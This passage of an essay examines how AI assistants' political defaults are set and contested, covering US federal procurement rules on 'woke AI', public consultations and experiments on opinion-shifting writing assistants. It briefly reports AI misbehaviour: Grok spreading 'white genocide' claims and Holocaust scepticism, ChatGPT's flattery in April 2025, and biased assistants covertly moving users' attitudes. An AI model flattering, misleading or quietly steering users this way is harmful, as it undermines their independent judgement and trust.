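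People also disagree about where balance should stop. OpenAI asks for balance where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and Anthropic asks for it where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so someone has to decide which questions those are. A wrong decision either misleads people by giving both sides of a settled question equal space, or takes a side by treating an open question as settled. A model built on either rule in 1800 might have presented slavery as a question on which reasonable people differ. In a society where everyone accepted slavery, it might not have mentioned any objection. Anthropic writes that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

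Both companies test for differences between the sides in current, mainly American, politics. If both parties give little weight to some group, such as prisoners or farm animals, an assistant that does the same will pass. Political opponents have a strong motive to complain about each other's assumptions, but much less reason to complain about one they share.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government has tried public ordering, though only for the AI systems it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that bars agencies from buying language models that don't follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity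 and inclusion).

The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. A supporter could say this was a clear case of ideology overriding fact, and the government shouldn't pay for it. An opponent could say that an order that names only one side's ideas as dogma isn't neutral either.

The order lets developers build in an ideological judgement if the user has asked for it or can readily see it. They can meet this requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. This adds another meaning of neutrality, closer to openness than to balance.

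OMB, the White House budget office, gave agencies their instructions in December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model and its risks, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for the vendor's bias tests and for any changes it made to satisfy a foreign government, which would cover a model like R1. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the instructions expire after two years unless OMB extends them. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the instructions don't prohibit any particular model.

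Merve Hickok (2026) of the Center for AI and Digital Policy thinks enforcement is weak. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, she objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that users' complaints go to the vendor instead of the government. Agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. Her organisation and others had warned OMB about xAI's model Grok, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the Holocaust death toll. By her account, the administration kept expanding its use of Grok. If so, critics had found a fault in a particular product and explained why it was a fault, but the people who could have acted on the complaint did not.

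The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, spent most of 2026 rewriting its contract terms. In its March draft, it asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the two principles. In its June draft, it required them to ensure compliance but dropped the mention of DEI. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that under the June draft the government could also test a model without warning, using benchmarks it need not reveal unless it acted on the results. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the draft, and that the principles were among the disputed points.

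The version that took effect on 19 October is milder. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it drops the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments" and requires contractors to make only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy. But the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and it may suspend a model at any time. A day later the Pentagon issued its own guidance, which keeps the two principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the contract language to its needs.

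### One default or many?

A purchasing rule can spread beyond the government if developers find it easier to sell everyone the same model. Suppose federal business is worth 10 to a developer, and a separate government version would cost 3. If using the government's preferred default for everyone would cost the developer only 1 in private sales, the developer will do that and keep 9. If it would cost 5, the developer will build the separate version and keep 7. If both options cost more than 10, the developer will stop selling to the government.

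Separate versions probably cost little to make, since a developer can change much through the system prompt alone. This makes a single national default less likely. But the value of federal business to a developer is hard to estimate. According to Hickok, xAI agreed to supply Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. A company that accepts such a price presumably hopes for later contracts or goodwill, and it might change its public model to win them.

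Vague standards also encourage uniformity. Vendors that don't know how the government will test for ideological content have reason to avoid any answer that might look unusual. Disclosure tends to encourage variety, because a developer can keep a distinctive default as long as buyers know about it, and buyers who can compare defaults have more reason to choose between them. But under the OMB instructions, vendors give their documents to agencies, so outside critics would benefit only if the agencies or the vendors also published them.

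Klein expected governments to get stuck with poor standards more easily than markets do. But the GSA changed its terms twice in seven months and OMB's instructions expire, so this rule has not been hard to alter so far. A later administration could keep the government's right to test models but test for a different ideology. The default would then change with elections, which would make permanent lock-in less likely but would hardly make the assistant neutral. China's requirement that models uphold "Core Socialist Values" is a much clearer case of a state imposing one default, because it covers what companies offer the public as well as what the state buys.

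### Asking the public

Developers have also asked people directly how models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method in which members of the public agree on principles through an online discussion platform, and developers then train a model to follow them.

OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects, and had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would have agreed with the model's 50 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement was over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

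OpenAI adopted some of the changes that these rankings suggested, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or as impractical. It chose the prompts and made the final decisions, all the participants could read English, and the company did not ask them afterward whether the changes reflected their views. OpenAI acknowledges these limits.

A consultation like this can show a developer that its default is unpopular, but it is not designed to find mistakes that most people share. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that were common across the group, so an objection from 3 percent of participants would have had little effect, even if it was as good as the abolitionists' objections to slavery, which were also once held by a small minority. The written reasons participants gave for their rankings may be more useful here than the rankings, since a developer can find a minority's argument persuasive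 before it becomes popular.

OpenAI suggests that later work might produce several defaults, each based on a different set of values. This would increase variety more directly than any other proposal here. It would also let people choose an assistant that never disagrees with them, unless each version would explain the others' views.

### Critics who use AI themselves

Consultations, complaints and elections correct a default only if some people disagree with it, and AI may influence whether they do. Jakesch and colleagues shifted people's views with an opinionated writing assistant in an experiment where more than 1,500 people each wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that those who wrote with the assistant were twice as likely to take its side as those who wrote without AI.

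Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two further experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects such as the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote. An assistant completed participants' sentences to favour one side. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that participants' attitudes in a later survey moved towards the assistant's position. Few people realise this is happening, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

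A user who doesn't notice the influence can't complain about it. She will think the new opinion is her own, and may defend the assistant's default as common sense if somebody later criticises it. Nobody could have missed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 in quite this way, because the model was talking to users rather than finishing their sentences.

The researchers made these assistants opinionated on purpose, so an ordinary one may have a smaller effect. However, *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that any assistant has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to suggest, even if its developer tries to keep it neutral. AI help also systematically alters how readers perceive writers and their opinions, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). An official who reads a hundred letters of complaint may therefore misjudge what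 the complainants believe.

People also defer to AI on simpler questions. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer 32.7 percent of the time when the system disagreed with them and 0.3 percent of the time when it agreed. Interacting with the system also made people's own judgements more biased. But these were quick judgements about pictures, and people may hold their moral convictions more firmly.

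Even a modest influence from assistants could matter if a minority is close to the size it needs to overturn a default. In the naming experiment by Centola and colleagues, about 25 percent of a group was enough to overturn a convention. Suppose 28 percent of people think a default is wrong, and their assistants talk one in seven of them out of it. Only 24 percent would still object, which is just below that threshold. The threshold will be different for real values, but an assistant that wins over a few dissenters could still keep a minority below it.

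### When AI corrects its users

AI can also correct the mistakes of the people who use it, including critics. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits people claim for it. The researchers had told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. After three exchanges, people who had received no warning about bias lowered their agreement with their original belief by an average of 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Of those who had held it strongly, 34 percent gave it up completely.

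Other participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning also showed a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party. It reduced the change in people's beliefs by 28 percent, and only 22 percent of those with strong beliefs gave them up. People who saw this warning wrote and argued more, so they did not ignore the conversation.

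DiGiuseppe and Robison gave Democrats and Republicans opposite warnings about the same system. At most one warning could have been right about the system's overall slant, but neither was clearly more effective than the other. Accusing an AI system of bias therefore seems to reduce its influence on people whether or not the accusation is fair, and here it kept some of them from being corrected. This gives politicians a reason to call an assistant biased when it keeps contradicting their claims.

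Most of the effect survived even the strongest warning, which is desirable only when the AI is right. The researchers asked people about their beliefs straight after the conversation, so we can't tell from this experiment how long the changes last. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also measured attitudes just after the writing task. In the study of conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues, the effect lasted at least two months, but that study tested a conversation full of evidence rather than a few suggested phrases.

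Critics can also use AI for their own research. Anthropic says marking thousands of answers by hand would have taken far too much work, and it has published its test so that others can run it. A small campaign group could now examine how a model treats prisoners across hundreds of questions, which would once have taken a large team.

The results would depend on which model marks the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of Anthropic's pairs, whereas human markers agreed on only 85 percent in a similar exercise. The models may be more consistent because they are better at the task, or because they learned similar habits from similar data. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the largest gap between the two models was over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one of the answers was polite but had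 not done what the user asked. By comparing several markers, a critic can find a default that only some of them have. A default that all of them have would probably go unnoticed unless someone who disagrees with it also reads the answers.
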